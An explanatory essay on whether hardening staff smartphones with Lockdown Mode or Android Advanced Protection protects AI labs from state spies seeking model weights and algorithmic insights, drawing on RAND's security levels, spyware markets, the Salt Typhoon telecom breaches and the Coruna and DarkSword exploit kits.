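# Whether hardening staff phones protects AI labs from state attackers

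## What is being protected, from whom, and what phone hardening does

Phone hardening means setting up and using a smartphone so that an attacker has fewer ways in. Current iPhones and Android phones each have a single setting that does much of this, called Lockdown Mode on iPhones and Advanced Protection on Android. Hardening is relevant to AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because their staff carry phones between home and work and foreign intelligence services have reason to want what the staff know.

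The intelligence service of a state that wants an AI lab's newest model can hack a researcher's personal phone. It can also recruit one of the researcher's colleagues, tamper with software or equipment the lab buys, or break into the company network directly. Security reports usually call each of these routes to the lab's secrets an "attack vector". If the researcher switches on Lockdown Mode, the phone becomes harder to hack, but the other three routes stay as they were. How much safer this makes the lab depends partly on how easily the state can use one of them instead.

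Whether hardening staff phones protects a lab depends partly on which secret the state is after, because a lab has two main kinds and one is easier to steal than the other.

### Model weights and algorithmic insights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's limits. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, explains that weights are valuable to a thief, who avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while RAND estimates that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

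The size of model weights gives them some protection. RAND put the weights of the leading models in the terabytes and expected them to grow, and a lab has a chance to notice and block a transfer that large. A lab can also keep weights in very few places. The second of RAND's five security levels already confines them to servers, with no copies on laptops or other local devices.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's analysis to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind a model. Some insights are large, such as a custom training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code, while others are tuning tricks that a researcher can explain in a few sentences. The small ones are not necessarily less valuable. Participants in the study's expert workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism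 of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Insights are also spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a lab cannot secure them in one place.

A terabyte of model weights is roughly 500 million times the size of a 300-word description of a training technique, which takes up about two kilobytes.

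A thief can use stolen weights immediately, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds from then on, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who stole that method before it was published could have made each of their later language models much more usable. A rich state with its own AI industry can benefit from either kind of theft. The two assets also overlap a little, because a model's weights can reveal some of the techniques used to build it.

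### How RAND grades attackers and defences

States put more effort into some targets than others, so RAND grades individual operations on a five-step scale of operational capacity (OC), which covers people, time, money and existing access. RAND also grades the defences around model weights on a matching scale of security levels (SL1 to SL5), and each level is meant to stop operations with the same OC number.

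| Attacker | Upper limit for one operation | Who typically runs it | Aim of the matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers | SL1: likely stops amateurs |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional attacks |
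| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with few resources but good access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops criminal syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year, $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most standard operations of this kind |
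| OC5 | 1,000 people, years of work, $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of these |

The last two rows matter most here. An OC4 operation combines hackers, specialists in recruiting agents and people trained for physical operations, with state help such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 of these a year. An OC5 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the money, plus expertise years ahead of public knowledge and access the state has built up over decades. Even the strongest states run only a handful. A lab that worries about states should therefore expect OC4 operations. It will face OC5 operations only if a government ranks the lab's models among its few most wanted targets.

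RAND is more cautious about its highest security level than about the others. It says SL1 to SL4 would "likely" stop the attackers each is designed to stop, but only that someone could plausibly claim this of SL5. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable for any lab.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for algorithmic insights, using the same five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures from the weight-security level of the same number and adds others for secrets that people can say aloud. A lab can aim for different levels on the two scales. If it thinks spies are mainly after its weights, for example, it might protect those to SL4 and its insights only to ISL2.

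These scales rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists for the weights study, and 20 took part in the later one. RAND's experts agreed fairly well on whether amateurs and criminals could carry out particular attacks, but much less on whether OC4 and OC5 could. The figures in the table's last two rows are best read as orders of magnitude.

### Where a phone appears among RAND's 38 routes

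RAND listed 38 routes to model weights. It kept a route on the list only if someone had demonstrably used it in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public. The 38 fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on a machine
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
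- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI software and models
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, the trade's term for working on people through bribes, threats or planted job candidates

The researcher's four routes are a coarser version of this list. Human intelligence corresponds to the insider route, supply chain attacks to the supplier route, and most of the hacking categories to the network route. Physical access, which ranges from a stolen laptop to an armed break-in, falls outside the four. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made the same kind of list for insights, they found 44 routes, six of them new. Most of the new ones involve seeing, hearing or talking, such as shoulder surfing, surveillance from inside or outside a building, and drawing secrets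 out of employees in friendly conversation.

Neither list has a separate category for phones, but they appear in several. RAND puts spyware found on the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky, a security company, under unauthorised code. The credentials category includes SIM swapping, in which a criminal gets a phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card and then receives the victim's calls and texts. Physical access includes a case in which US border officers pressed a NASA employee to let them search his work phone. Attackers can also use phones for eavesdropping and related, more technical methods. These attacks have little in common except the device, so hardening it can't stop them all. For example, no setting on a handset stops a phone company from handing over the number.

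The lists also do not show how far each route gets an attacker. RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if several steps remained. A phone's presence on the list therefore means that compromising one can be a useful step, but whether that is enough to complete a theft depends on the asset.

### How states get into phones

Most software flaws stop being useful to attackers once the maker publishes a fix and users install it. A zero-day is a flaw the maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists and even a fully updated phone is vulnerable. A zero-click attack takes over a device without its owner tapping a link, opening a file or doing anything else. An incoming message can be enough, because the phone processes it automatically. The most prized phone attacks are zero-click attacks that exploit zero-days.

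A state does not have to find these flaws itself, because private companies sell governments phone-hacking software, known as mercenary spyware. The best-known seller is the Israeli firm NSO Group. According to RAND, for years one NSO attack on Apple's iMessage let every NSO client run malicious software on any iPhone in the world without the owner noticing.

The flaws are sold in separate markets, where RAND puts the price of a single zero-day between $10,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the platform. At the top price, one flaw would use up 25% of an OC4 budget and 0.25% of an OC5 budget. These shares probably overstate the burden on a state, because RAND notes that reusing a tool the state already has costs little. But with each use, the victim or the phone's maker may discover the flaw and fix it, which would close it to the state's other operations too.

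Capable states may also hold zero-days in bulk. RAND describes a Chinese law that requires people who find a flaw to tell the state before they tell the company that can fix it, and concludes that the state probably has access to most flaws reported from China before a fix is out. An attacker with 50 zero-days is harder to stop than one with two because it can lose several and carry on.

### What a hacked phone gives an attacker

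Spyware with full control of a researcher's phone gives its operator roughly the same access as the owner, plus some data the owner never looks at. The operator can read messages, including those in encrypted apps, because the phone decrypts them to display them. Contacts show whom the researcher knows, and location history shows where the researcher goes and when. Both help an intelligence service that wants to approach someone in person. The phone may also receive or generate the one-time codes that the researcher types to log in to work accounts.

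A phone's microphone is probably the biggest risk to a lab's insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name employees' phones among the devices whose microphones and cameras let an attacker follow sensitive work without stealing any files. If a researcher explains a new training method across a table with a hacked phone on it, the attacker may have the method within a few minutes. RAND also cites a 2023 paper by Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad, which showed that an attacker can, in some circumstances, identify a password with high probability from a phone recording of someone typing it.

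If a lab keeps its weights only on servers, they are not on the phone, and an attacker who wants them has to use something from the phone, such as a password or the name of an unhappy colleague, to get access somewhere else. The lab can make that harder without changing the phone. Hardware security keys, small devices that staff plug in or tap to log in, make stolen codes much less useful, and RAND recommends them from SL2 upwards.

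### What the hardened modes switch off

Updates fix flaws that someone has already found. The hardened modes switch off features that are likely to contain unknown flaws, especially those a stranger can reach remotely.

According to Apple's *Harden your devices against mercenary spyware with Lockdown Mode*, an iPhone in this mode blocks most message attachments other than images and shows no link previews. It also blocks FaceTime calls from anyone the owner has not contacted before and, while locked, wired connections to computers and accessories. The browser does not use just-in-time compilation, which speeds up web pages by translating their code into machine instructions as they run, unless the owner exempts a trusted site. A phone in this mode cannot enrol in mobile device management, the software employers use to manage staff phones, so a lab that wants both has to enrol the phone first.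 EFF, the US digital rights organisation, adds that the mode turns off web fonts and WebAssembly, another fast form of web code, and warns that some sites will look strange or lose their images.

Android's mode takes much the same approach. Google's *Improve device security with Advanced Protection for Android* lists changes to the Chrome browser, which stops optimising JavaScript, turns off an advanced graphics feature and uses encrypted connections where it can. Google's *Advanced Protection Mode*, a page for app developers, adds that the phone does not connect to old 2G mobile networks or to Wi-Fi networks with outdated WEP encryption, and does not install apps from outside approved stores. Android also keeps a log for investigators, which Android Authority describes as an encrypted record in the cloud that helps an owner find out later whether someone broke in.

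Apart from that log, these measures all act before a break-in. Neither mode mutes the microphone or removes the researcher's messages, so spyware that gets through can collect the same things it could on any other phone.

In 2026 Apple said it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device with Lockdown Mode switched on, as TechRadar's *Apple says its iPhone Lockdown Mode has never been hacked by spyware* reported, and outside analysts had seen the mode block known spyware campaigns. This is decent evidence that the mode protects against commercial spyware, which researchers look for and regularly catch, but weaker evidence that it protects against the best state operations. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of from highly resourced states had never become public.

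### Why the dispute is about marginal value

Few people in this debate dispute that states can hack phones or that hardening makes this more difficult. The disagreement is about marginal value, which is the extra protection a lab gains from one more measure, given its existing defenses. A measure can work as its maker promises and still have low marginal value if the attacker has other equally good ways to get the same secret.

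Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose a state tries all four routes against a lab, and success or failure on one has no effect on the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

P = 1 − (1 − phone) × (1 − insider) × (1 − supplier) × (1 − network),

where each word stands for the chance of success on that route. Let hardening cut the phone's chance from 30 percent to 10 percent. In a lab where each of the other routes has a 20 percent chance, the overall risk falls from 64 percent to 54 percent, a gain of ten points. In a lab where each of the others has a 60 percent chance, it falls from 95.5 percent to 94.2 percent. The phones and the settings are identical in the two labs, and hardening is worth about eight times as much in the first. The gain always equals the cut in the phone's chance multiplied by the chance that every other route fails. RAND makes the same point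 without the algebra: additional spending against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another.

The result also depends on how the attacker behaves. A state that picks only its most promising route would choose the phone in the first lab. Hardening would push it to another route, and its chance of success would drop from 30 percent to 20 percent. In the second lab, the same state would not have chosen the phone anyway, so hardening would gain the lab nothing. If the other routes cost the state more or carry a greater risk of discovery, hardening may make it give up instead of switching.

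The weakest assumption is that the routes are independent, and it matters most for the weights. An attacker who compromises a phone that holds no weights has almost no chance of reaching them through the phone alone. Hardening can therefore protect the weights only by denying the attacker the passwords, names and conversations that would make one of the other three routes easier.

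## The case that phone hardening adds little

A sceptic can accept everything Apple and Google say about their hardened modes and still doubt that a lab gains much from them. A determined state has plenty of other ways into a lab, the model weights are not on anyone's phone, and phone companies hold some of the information a spy would look for on a phone.

### A state has many other routes

RAND found that strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organisation from the others. Phones appear in only a few of its nine categories, so a lab whose staff all use Lockdown Mode is still open to bribery, tampered software and break-ins. States also have more options than other attackers. Eight of RAND's 38 attack routes are probably out of reach for amateurs and criminals but feasible for state operations, and RAND assumes that states have further methods unknown to outside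 experts.

Hardening phones adds less when the state has many other routes into the lab, even if each one is difficult. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hardening cuts the chance of a successful phone attack by 20 percentage points and that each other route has a 10 percent chance of success. With three other routes, all of them fail 73 percent of the time, so hardening lowers the lab's overall risk by about 15 points. With 20 other routes, all of them fail only 12 percent of the time, so hardening lowers the risk by about 2.4 points.

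The problem is somewhat smaller than these numbers imply. In practice, the twenty routes would overlap, because one good control, such as hardware security keys, can close several at once. Few attack operations have enough people to try all twenty.

RAND also draws a different lesson from its finding, advising labs to cover every category. It says the most important concern at SL2 is to leave no "blind spots", and an unprotected phone is one. The finding shows that a lab can't rely on phone hardening alone, but it doesn't show that hardening adds little.

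A more fatalistic argument is that no defence will stop a top intelligence service that wants something. The computer scientist James Mickens gave a comic version of it in *This World of Ours* (2014), which divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. He writes that a good password and some caution with strange emails will probably be enough against everyone else, but that nothing will stop Mossad, which can replace your phone with a phone-shaped piece of uranium if it wants your data.

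Mickens's joke about Mossad suits the sceptic, but his essay is mainly a complaint about priorities. He thinks security researchers spend too much time on exotic attacks, such as controlling a pacemaker by radio, and too little on ordinary needs, such as an automated way to generate passwords that are both strong and easy to remember. This is a good reason for a lab to fix passwords, logins and updates before worrying about zero-click attacks. It hardly justifies leaving a phone's hardened mode off, since turning it on takes little effort away from the basics.

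Taken literally, the joke also treats all state operations as the same. A top cyber power can run far more OC4 operations than OC5 ones, and an OC4 operation can run out of money or time. An intelligence service that can't be kept from its most wanted target might therefore still be kept from its fiftieth. The view that defense is futile is easier to defend for OC5 operations. Some of RAND's experts claimed that no system could be a significant hurdle to them, while others thought that even SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker.

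Even if nothing can stop an OC5 attacker, that isn't an argument against hardening phones in particular, because guards at the data centre would be as pointless as Lockdown Mode. A sceptic who wants the lab to spend its money on something better than phone hardening needs a reason to think some other defence works.

### The weights are several steps away from the phone

The sceptic's better argument is that a lab at SL2 or above keeps its weights only on servers, so a state that controls a researcher's phone must still do most of the work of stealing them. The table lists the steps of the attack, from the phone to the stolen weights, with the controls RAND recommends at each.

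| Step | What the attacker has to do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take over the phone | Prompt updates (within seven days at SL2, two days for critical fixes at SL3) and hardening |
| 2 | Log in to the lab's systems as the researcher | A hardware security key, and a rule that sensitive work happens only on the internal network or through a secure connection to it (SL2) |
| 3 | Get permission to work with the weights | Short lists of authorised people: 100 for access with limited output, 50 for direct access on an isolated network, 20 for making copies (SL3) |
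| 4 | Read the weights themselves | Software that lets staff run or adjust the model but makes the weights hard to copy (SL3) |
| 5 | Move the weights out of the lab | Limits on how much data can leave, and alarms for unusual traffic (SL3); limits built into the hardware of every connection (SL4) |

Hardening a phone affects only the first step of an attack. A state that bribes an engineer instead may begin at step 3 or 4, and one that tampers with the lab's software may begin at step 4. Whichever route it takes, the state still has to get the weights out.

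The controls at the later steps also make it matter less whether the person logged in is a spy or an employee. RAND says that reducing insider risk is a key goal of SL3, and that this also reduces the risk from outsiders who pose as insiders or take over employees' devices. A lab needs protection against dishonest staff anyway, because phone hardening can't stop an employee from taking a bribe. Protection that stops a dishonest researcher from copying the weights should also stop a spy using an honest researcher's account, because the spy has the same permissions.

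Only some of the insider controls carry over in this way. Short access lists, restrictive software and independent layers of defence work against both kinds of attacker. RAND's programme against insiders also includes background checks, warnings about prosecution and training for staff to report odd behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report in which almost 40 percent of the convictions for data theft by employees involved warning signs that people had noticed before the arrest. These three measures do little against spyware, because the researcher whose phone it infects is loyal, passes the background check and behaves normally.

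### A limit on copying works against every route

The controls at step 5 are the sceptic's best example because they work whichever route a thief takes. RAND's SL3 includes a few ways to control copying. One lets researchers run any code on the server that holds the weights but limits how much data can leave it.

RAND suggests, for example, that each approved researcher could take out one gigabyte a month. At that rate, a thief using one researcher's account would need about 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model. The delay is the same whether the thief got the account by hacking a phone, bribing the researcher or breaking into the network.

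In the first lab of the earlier four-route example, which used invented numbers, hardening cut the chance that a state got through by at least one route from 64 percent to 54 percent. Suppose a state that gets through still has to copy the weights, and a copying limit stops it nine times out of ten. The risk of theft is then 6.4 percent without hardening and 5.4 percent with it. The copying limit alone lowers the risk by almost 58 percentage points, and hardening lowers it by one more.

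If the copying limit fails, the full ten points return. The sceptic's case therefore depends on how well the last controls hold, and there are several reasons to doubt that they will.

The individual allowance protects much less if a state controls many accounts. RAND proposes giving allowances to no more than about 50 accounts. A state that controlled all 50 could take out 50 gigabytes a month and have a whole one-terabyte model in 20 months. It might not need the whole model, because a thief can store each weight less precisely and still have a decent model, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that the useful size is no more than a tenth of the actual size. At a tenth of the size, 50 accounts would need two months and a single account more than eight years.

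A limit on everyone's combined output works much better. RAND suggests keeping it below 1 percent of the weights a year, which would hold a thief to ten gigabytes a year from a one-terabyte model, however many accounts the thief controlled. At that rate, even the reduced 100-gigabyte version would take ten years. At SL4, RAND recommends a hardware limit on all connections combined, for example through low-capacity cables. It gives 5 percent a year as a possible ceiling but says the right figure needs more research.

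The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to that work. The limits would certainly force some researchers to change their tools. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally gives full access to the weights, which none of its SL3 options permits. If a lab makes exceptions for such tools, a thief can use the exceptions too.

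SL3 is also one level too low to protect against standard state operations. SL4 includes a wait of at least 24 hours before anyone can change the software that controls access to the weights. RAND explains that without that wait, an attacker who controls several employees' devices could propose a malicious change on one, approve it on another and finish overnight.

Attackers have completed a chain like this at LastPass, a security company that makes software for storing passwords. According to RAND, they used a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer to install software that recorded keystrokes, then used the employee's password to get into sensitive company material. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, so updating the program would have blocked that route. LastPass's controls later in the chain did not stop the attackers.

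The sceptic's argument about the weights largely holds for a lab that enforces a low combined limit on outgoing data with few exceptions, but it is much weaker for a lab that doesn't. It also applies only to the weights. A spy can listen through a phone as a researcher describes a new training method, and a limit measured in gigabytes does nothing to prevent that.

### Phone companies hold some of the same information

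Calls and ordinary text messages pass through a phone company's equipment, so an attacker inside the company can collect them without touching the phone, regardless of its settings.

A Chinese hacking group called Salt Typhoon breached several of the largest US phone companies. *US Congress email breach linked to China's 'Salt Typhoon' spy campaign* (Singh, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that attributes the campaign to China's main intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security. China denies this. US agencies began investigating in spring 2024, but *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon's Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* (Defense-Aerospace) traces the activity back to at least 2019.

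In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed what the hackers had taken. Their joint statement, which TechTarget quotes, lists three things:

- customers' call records
- the private communications of a "limited number" of people, mostly in government or politics
- information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders

The Record's *US agencies confirm Beijing-linked telecom breach involving call records of politicians, wiretaps* cites news reports that the hackers entered AT&T, Verizon and Lumen and went after the systems that police and intelligence agencies use for wiretaps. They also tried to get data from phones used by Donald Trump, JD Vance and staff of Kamala Harris. The call records showed whom a person had spoken to, when, for how long and from where. ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* quotes a US official as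 saying the group also recorded the calls of "very senior" political figures.

A foreign service could use the same kind of records to learn which researchers at a lab talk to each other, who often calls a recruiter and where each of them goes. That would help it choose whom to approach. Nothing in the FBI and CISA statement suggests that the hackers targeted AI researchers. But officials cited by Fortune (2024) thought the group wanted wide access to Americans' information, beyond the wiretap systems, so a researcher's records could be among those taken.

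Removing the Salt Typhoon hackers has been slow. In December 2024, officials believed the hackers probably still had access, according to The Record's *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems*. In September 2025, the FBI said the group had hit organisations in more than 80 countries. The US Defense Department found that the group had spent almost a year in the networks of the National Guard, the states' military reserve. In December 2025, investigators discovered a breach of email accounts used by staff of several House of Representatives committees, though ITPro reported that it was unclear whether the hackers had fully accessed the emails. In February 2026, Norway's security service described successful campaigns by the group in Norway, according to ITPro's *Security expert warns Salt Typhoon is becoming 'more dangerous'*.

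Reporting in 2026 made the US phone network look less secure. In August a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned phone companies had kept equipment, data centre space and network links in the United States despite government efforts to remove them. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of the companies' networks appeared in the routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. In November, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reported that the US government had been warned four years earlier that weaknesses in the networks had created a "perilous" situation.

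SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that the group compromised hundreds of companies, but that T-Mobile largely avoided a widespread breach because it caught the intruders early. After months of searching for suspicious activity, its security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre near Seattle and cut the compromised system's cable. A lab has little control over how phone companies defend their networks. It can choose its own phone company, but it doesn't run the network, and its staff also talk to people who use other companies.

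Staff can prevent much of the damage themselves by using apps with end-to-end encryption, which scrambles messages and calls on the sender's phone and unscrambles them only on the recipient's. Singh describes access to unencrypted calls, texts and voicemails. A phone company that carries an encrypted call can't hear it, and neither can anyone who has hacked the company. The company also makes no ordinary call record, because its equipment handles the call as internet data. It can still see which mobile masts the phone connects to, so encryption doesn't hide where a researcher goes.

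Tapping the phone network also gives a spy less than hacking the phone does, because it doesn't provide files, photos, notes or the sound of a meeting held near the phone. RAND lists other ways to overhear a room, including laser microphones, which the Soviet Union was using from as far as 1,600 feet away by 1947. These methods need someone within range of the building, while spyware can send a recording of the meeting to an operator in another country.

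If a lab's staff move their conversations to encrypted apps, the phones at each end become the main places where anyone can still read or hear them. A state that used to get the conversations from the phone company then has more reason to hack the phones, which makes hardening them more useful.

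## The case that phone hardening is worth doing

People who recommend hardened phones usually have journalists, politicians and activists in mind, because governments have often used spyware against them. Apple's *Lockdown Mode support* says the mode is for the very few people whom sophisticated attackers might target personally "because of who they are or what they do". When Apple announced the mode, a spyware expert quoted by Fortune (2022) said that giving attackers fewer ways in would raise spyware firms' costs and so make it harder for repressive governments to hack people at high risk.

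Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates spyware, gives similar advice. In August 2026 Apple warned customers in 110 countries of suspected spyware attacks, and Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026) advised anyone who got a warning to switch on Lockdown Mode. A lab would do better to switch it on beforehand, because a spy may already have heard important conversations by the time a warning arrives.

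Apple and Citizen Lab are advising individuals. A lab is a different kind of target because many of its employees know the same secrets, so a state needs to hack only one of those employees to learn them.

### Remote phone attacks are convenient

A state that wants to recruit an insider has to find a willing employee, approach that person and keep the arrangement secret. To tamper with something the lab buys, it first has to get inside the supplier. But it can attack a phone remotely from its own country, with nobody near the lab.

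Opening a web page can be enough to expose a phone to attack. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers target iOS and Android users with n-day exploits* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the security firm Sekoia found that attackers had planted code on real websites, including those of a Ukrainian gas producer and a US chemical industry association. They had also cloned the website of a luxury hotel near the UK Ministry of Defence. The code identified each visitor's phone and browser and attacked immediately if the software was old enough. For a week, the attackers also hid their code in a Ukrainian web analytics service whose script runs on thousands of sites. Sekoia linked the campaign, with moderate to high confidence, to APT29, a group tied to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. A state interested in AI could do the same with websites that AI researchers read.

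A state can also repeat a phone attack on one employee after another. Suppose 200 employees know how a new training method works, and each attempt to hack one of their phones has a 2 percent chance of success (both numbers are invented). If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. If hardening cuts the chance per phone to 0.2 percent, the overall chance falls to 33 percent. But if only half of the employees harden their phones, it falls only to 89 percent, because the other hundred phones are as vulnerable as before.

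Real attempts are not independent, because an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) that works on one phone will probably work on every other phone with the same software. A state with a good exploit might therefore need only one unhardened phone, which makes it even more important that everyone who knows the secret has a hardened one.

The lab can also share the secret with fewer people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation, sharing each secret with as few people as possible, as the central principle for protecting insights. In the example, cutting the group from 200 people to 20 lowers the risk to 33 percent without hardening any phones. Hardening those 20 phones as well lowers it to about 4 percent.

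Phone attacks are also hard to trace to a particular government. Google tracks one group behind recent iPhone attacks as UNC6353 and calls it a suspected Russian espionage group. The Hacker News (2026) reports that very little else is known about the group, and that one of its tools deletes its own files from the phone after sending the stolen data. Free Press Journal's *Russia-Linked Hackers Used Compromised Websites To Steal Data From Unpatched iPhones* notes that nobody has independently confirmed Sekoia's link between the October campaign and APT29. A government can deny an operation like this more easily than a bribe to an employee who might confess. Still, Sekoia named a suspect within weeks of spotting the campaign, so working remotely doesn't guarantee anonymity.

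Supporters argue that hardening phones is worthwhile even though states have other ways to steal secrets, because those ways are harder. A state that can't hack the phones can still bribe an engineer, but it then needs a recruiter and a willing engineer, and must accept the consequences if someone talks. It may decide that some secrets aren't worth the trouble.

### Many attackers have few other ways in

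A government that buys mercenary spyware may have only one good route into the lab, while the sceptic is thinking of a state with several. The spyware gives it a phone-hacking tool built by specialists, but not an agent inside the lab, access to the lab's suppliers or a team that can break into a well-defended network. Such a government is much better at hacking phones than at getting in any other way, so hardening phones weakens its best method of attack.

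How much this matters depends on the attacker's operational capacity. The table gives invented chances of success for a state that tries all four routes to learn an algorithmic insight people have discussed aloud. The overall risk is calculated with the same formula as before, assuming the routes are independent.

| Attacker | Phone, before and after hardening | Insider | Supplier | Network | Overall risk, before and after | Gain from hardening |
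|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 20%, 5% | 5% | 2% | 10% | 33.0%, 20.4% | 12.6 points |
| OC4 | 50%, 25% | 30% | 20% | 40% | 83.2%, 74.8% | 8.4 points |
| OC5 | 90%, 80% | 80% | 70% | 80% | 99.88%, 99.76% | 0.12 points |

An OC3 operation could not afford a zero-day at the top of RAND's price range, so its chance of compromising phones depends on getting a tool that someone else developed. It also has few other ways to attack if it can't compromise the phones, and hardening them removes more than a third of the total risk.

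Hardening staff phones lowers a lab's risk from an OC4 attacker by several points, though the risk stays high because the attacker still has several workable routes. A lab is also much more likely to face an OC4 operation than an OC5 one.

At OC5 the gain almost disappears, because the attacker can probably find a way around the hardened mode and has other good routes if it can't. Supporters can concede this and still recommend hardening, because most of the operations a lab might face are smaller.

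The supporters' numbers for weaker attackers may be too favourable, though. Participants in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5. Even an amateur can buy a researcher a drink and ask questions, and employees give secrets away in conference talks and casual conversation. If the insider route has a 50 percent chance of success for the OC3 attacker instead of 5 percent, the gain from hardening falls from 12.6 percentage points to 6.6. That reduction is still useful, but it leaves the lab with a 58 percent risk, mostly from people talking.

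Weaker governments may also have less use for what they steal. A country that has to buy its spyware may lack the chips, data and engineers to apply an insight. It could sell the insight or pass it to an ally, but its direct benefit would be smaller than that of a state with a large AI industry. Hardening therefore looks better when every operation counts equally than when operations are weighted by the harm they could do, because the rare OC5 operations probably come from the states that would gain most.

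### How Coruna and DarkSword spread

Weaker attackers matter here only if they can get good phone exploits, and two reports Google published in March 2026 show that some can.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits for iPhones running software released between September 2019 and December 2023. The exploits form five chains, each using several flaws in turn to take control of the phone. The group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a single chain that uses six flaws to attack iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Attackers delivered both the kit and the DarkSword chain through websites. The table shows who used them, with Sekoia's findings in the last row.

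| Tool | When | User | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coruna | February 2025 | A customer of a commercial surveillance company | Selected individuals |
| Coruna | Summer 2025 | UNC6353, suspected Russian spies | Selected iPhone users visiting hacked Ukrainian websites |
| Coruna | End of 2025 | UNC6691, criminals operating from China | Anyone with a vulnerable iPhone who visited their fake finance websites |
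| DarkSword | November 2025 | UNC6748, an unidentified group | Users in Saudi Arabia, through a website imitating Snapchat |
| DarkSword | November 2025 to January 2026 | PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company, and a customer | Users in Turkey and Malaysia |
| DarkSword | December 2025 to March 2026 | UNC6353 | Visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites |
| A chain built on DarkSword | Found in October 2026 | APT29, according to Sekoia | Visitors to hacked and cloned websites in several countries |

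These groups did not have to build the tools or even understand them fully. UNC6353's version of DarkSword contains a comment in Russian suggesting that its operators did not know whether one step in the code was necessary. The criminals used Coruna to look for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details. Two of the flaws Coruna exploits had been used as zero-days in an operation that the security company Kaspersky discovered in 2023, so within about two years thieves could exploit flaws that a more capable attacker had used first. Google Threat Intelligence Group could not establish how Coruna changed hands but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits.

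DarkSword's users could take information that would interest anyone spying on a lab. UNC6748 installed malware that could record through the phone's microphone, which would be enough to overhear a technical meeting. UNC6353's version collected messages, notes, calendars, contacts and location history, although it did not run continuously.

The idea that exploits flow from strong attackers to weak ones fits Coruna better than DarkSword. UNC6748 and PARS Defense were using DarkSword almost a year before Sekoia reported that APT29, which works for a major intelligence service, had used a chain built on it. A well-resourced state will apparently reuse known exploits when they are good enough. Hardening could stop some of these operations, although the state might have a better exploit in reserve for a target it really wants.

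There is good evidence that both tools fail against phones in Lockdown Mode. Coruna stops if it detects that the mode is on or that the visitor is browsing privately, so its developers may have wanted to avoid cautious users as well as phones they couldn't hack. Google's report on DarkSword mentions no such check, but both browser flaws that DarkSword can use to get in involve just-in-time compilation, which Lockdown Mode turns off. Apple's *Update iOS to protect your iPhone from web attacks* does not name the tools, but it describes attacks like these and says that Lockdown Mode protected even phones running out-of-date software.

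Apple also says that fully updated phones were not at risk. Apple had already fixed all the flaws Coruna exploited by the time Google saw attackers using it, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). Both Google reports recommend updating first, and Lockdown Mode for people who can't update. A researcher who installed every update promptly would have gained no extra protection from Lockdown Mode against either tool. The spread of old exploits is a stronger argument for updating staff phones than for hardening them.

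Hardening is more useful when an employee puts off an update or the attacker has a zero-day. Attackers used three of DarkSword's six flaws before Apple had fixed them. A kit that relied entirely on zero-days would work on an updated phone, and switching off the vulnerable feature could then be the only protection. Blastpass, a 2023 attack that used zero-days to install NSO's Pegasus spyware through iMessage, is a better test of this. Engadget's *iPhone Lockdown Mode* says that researchers found phones in Lockdown Mode completely immune to it.

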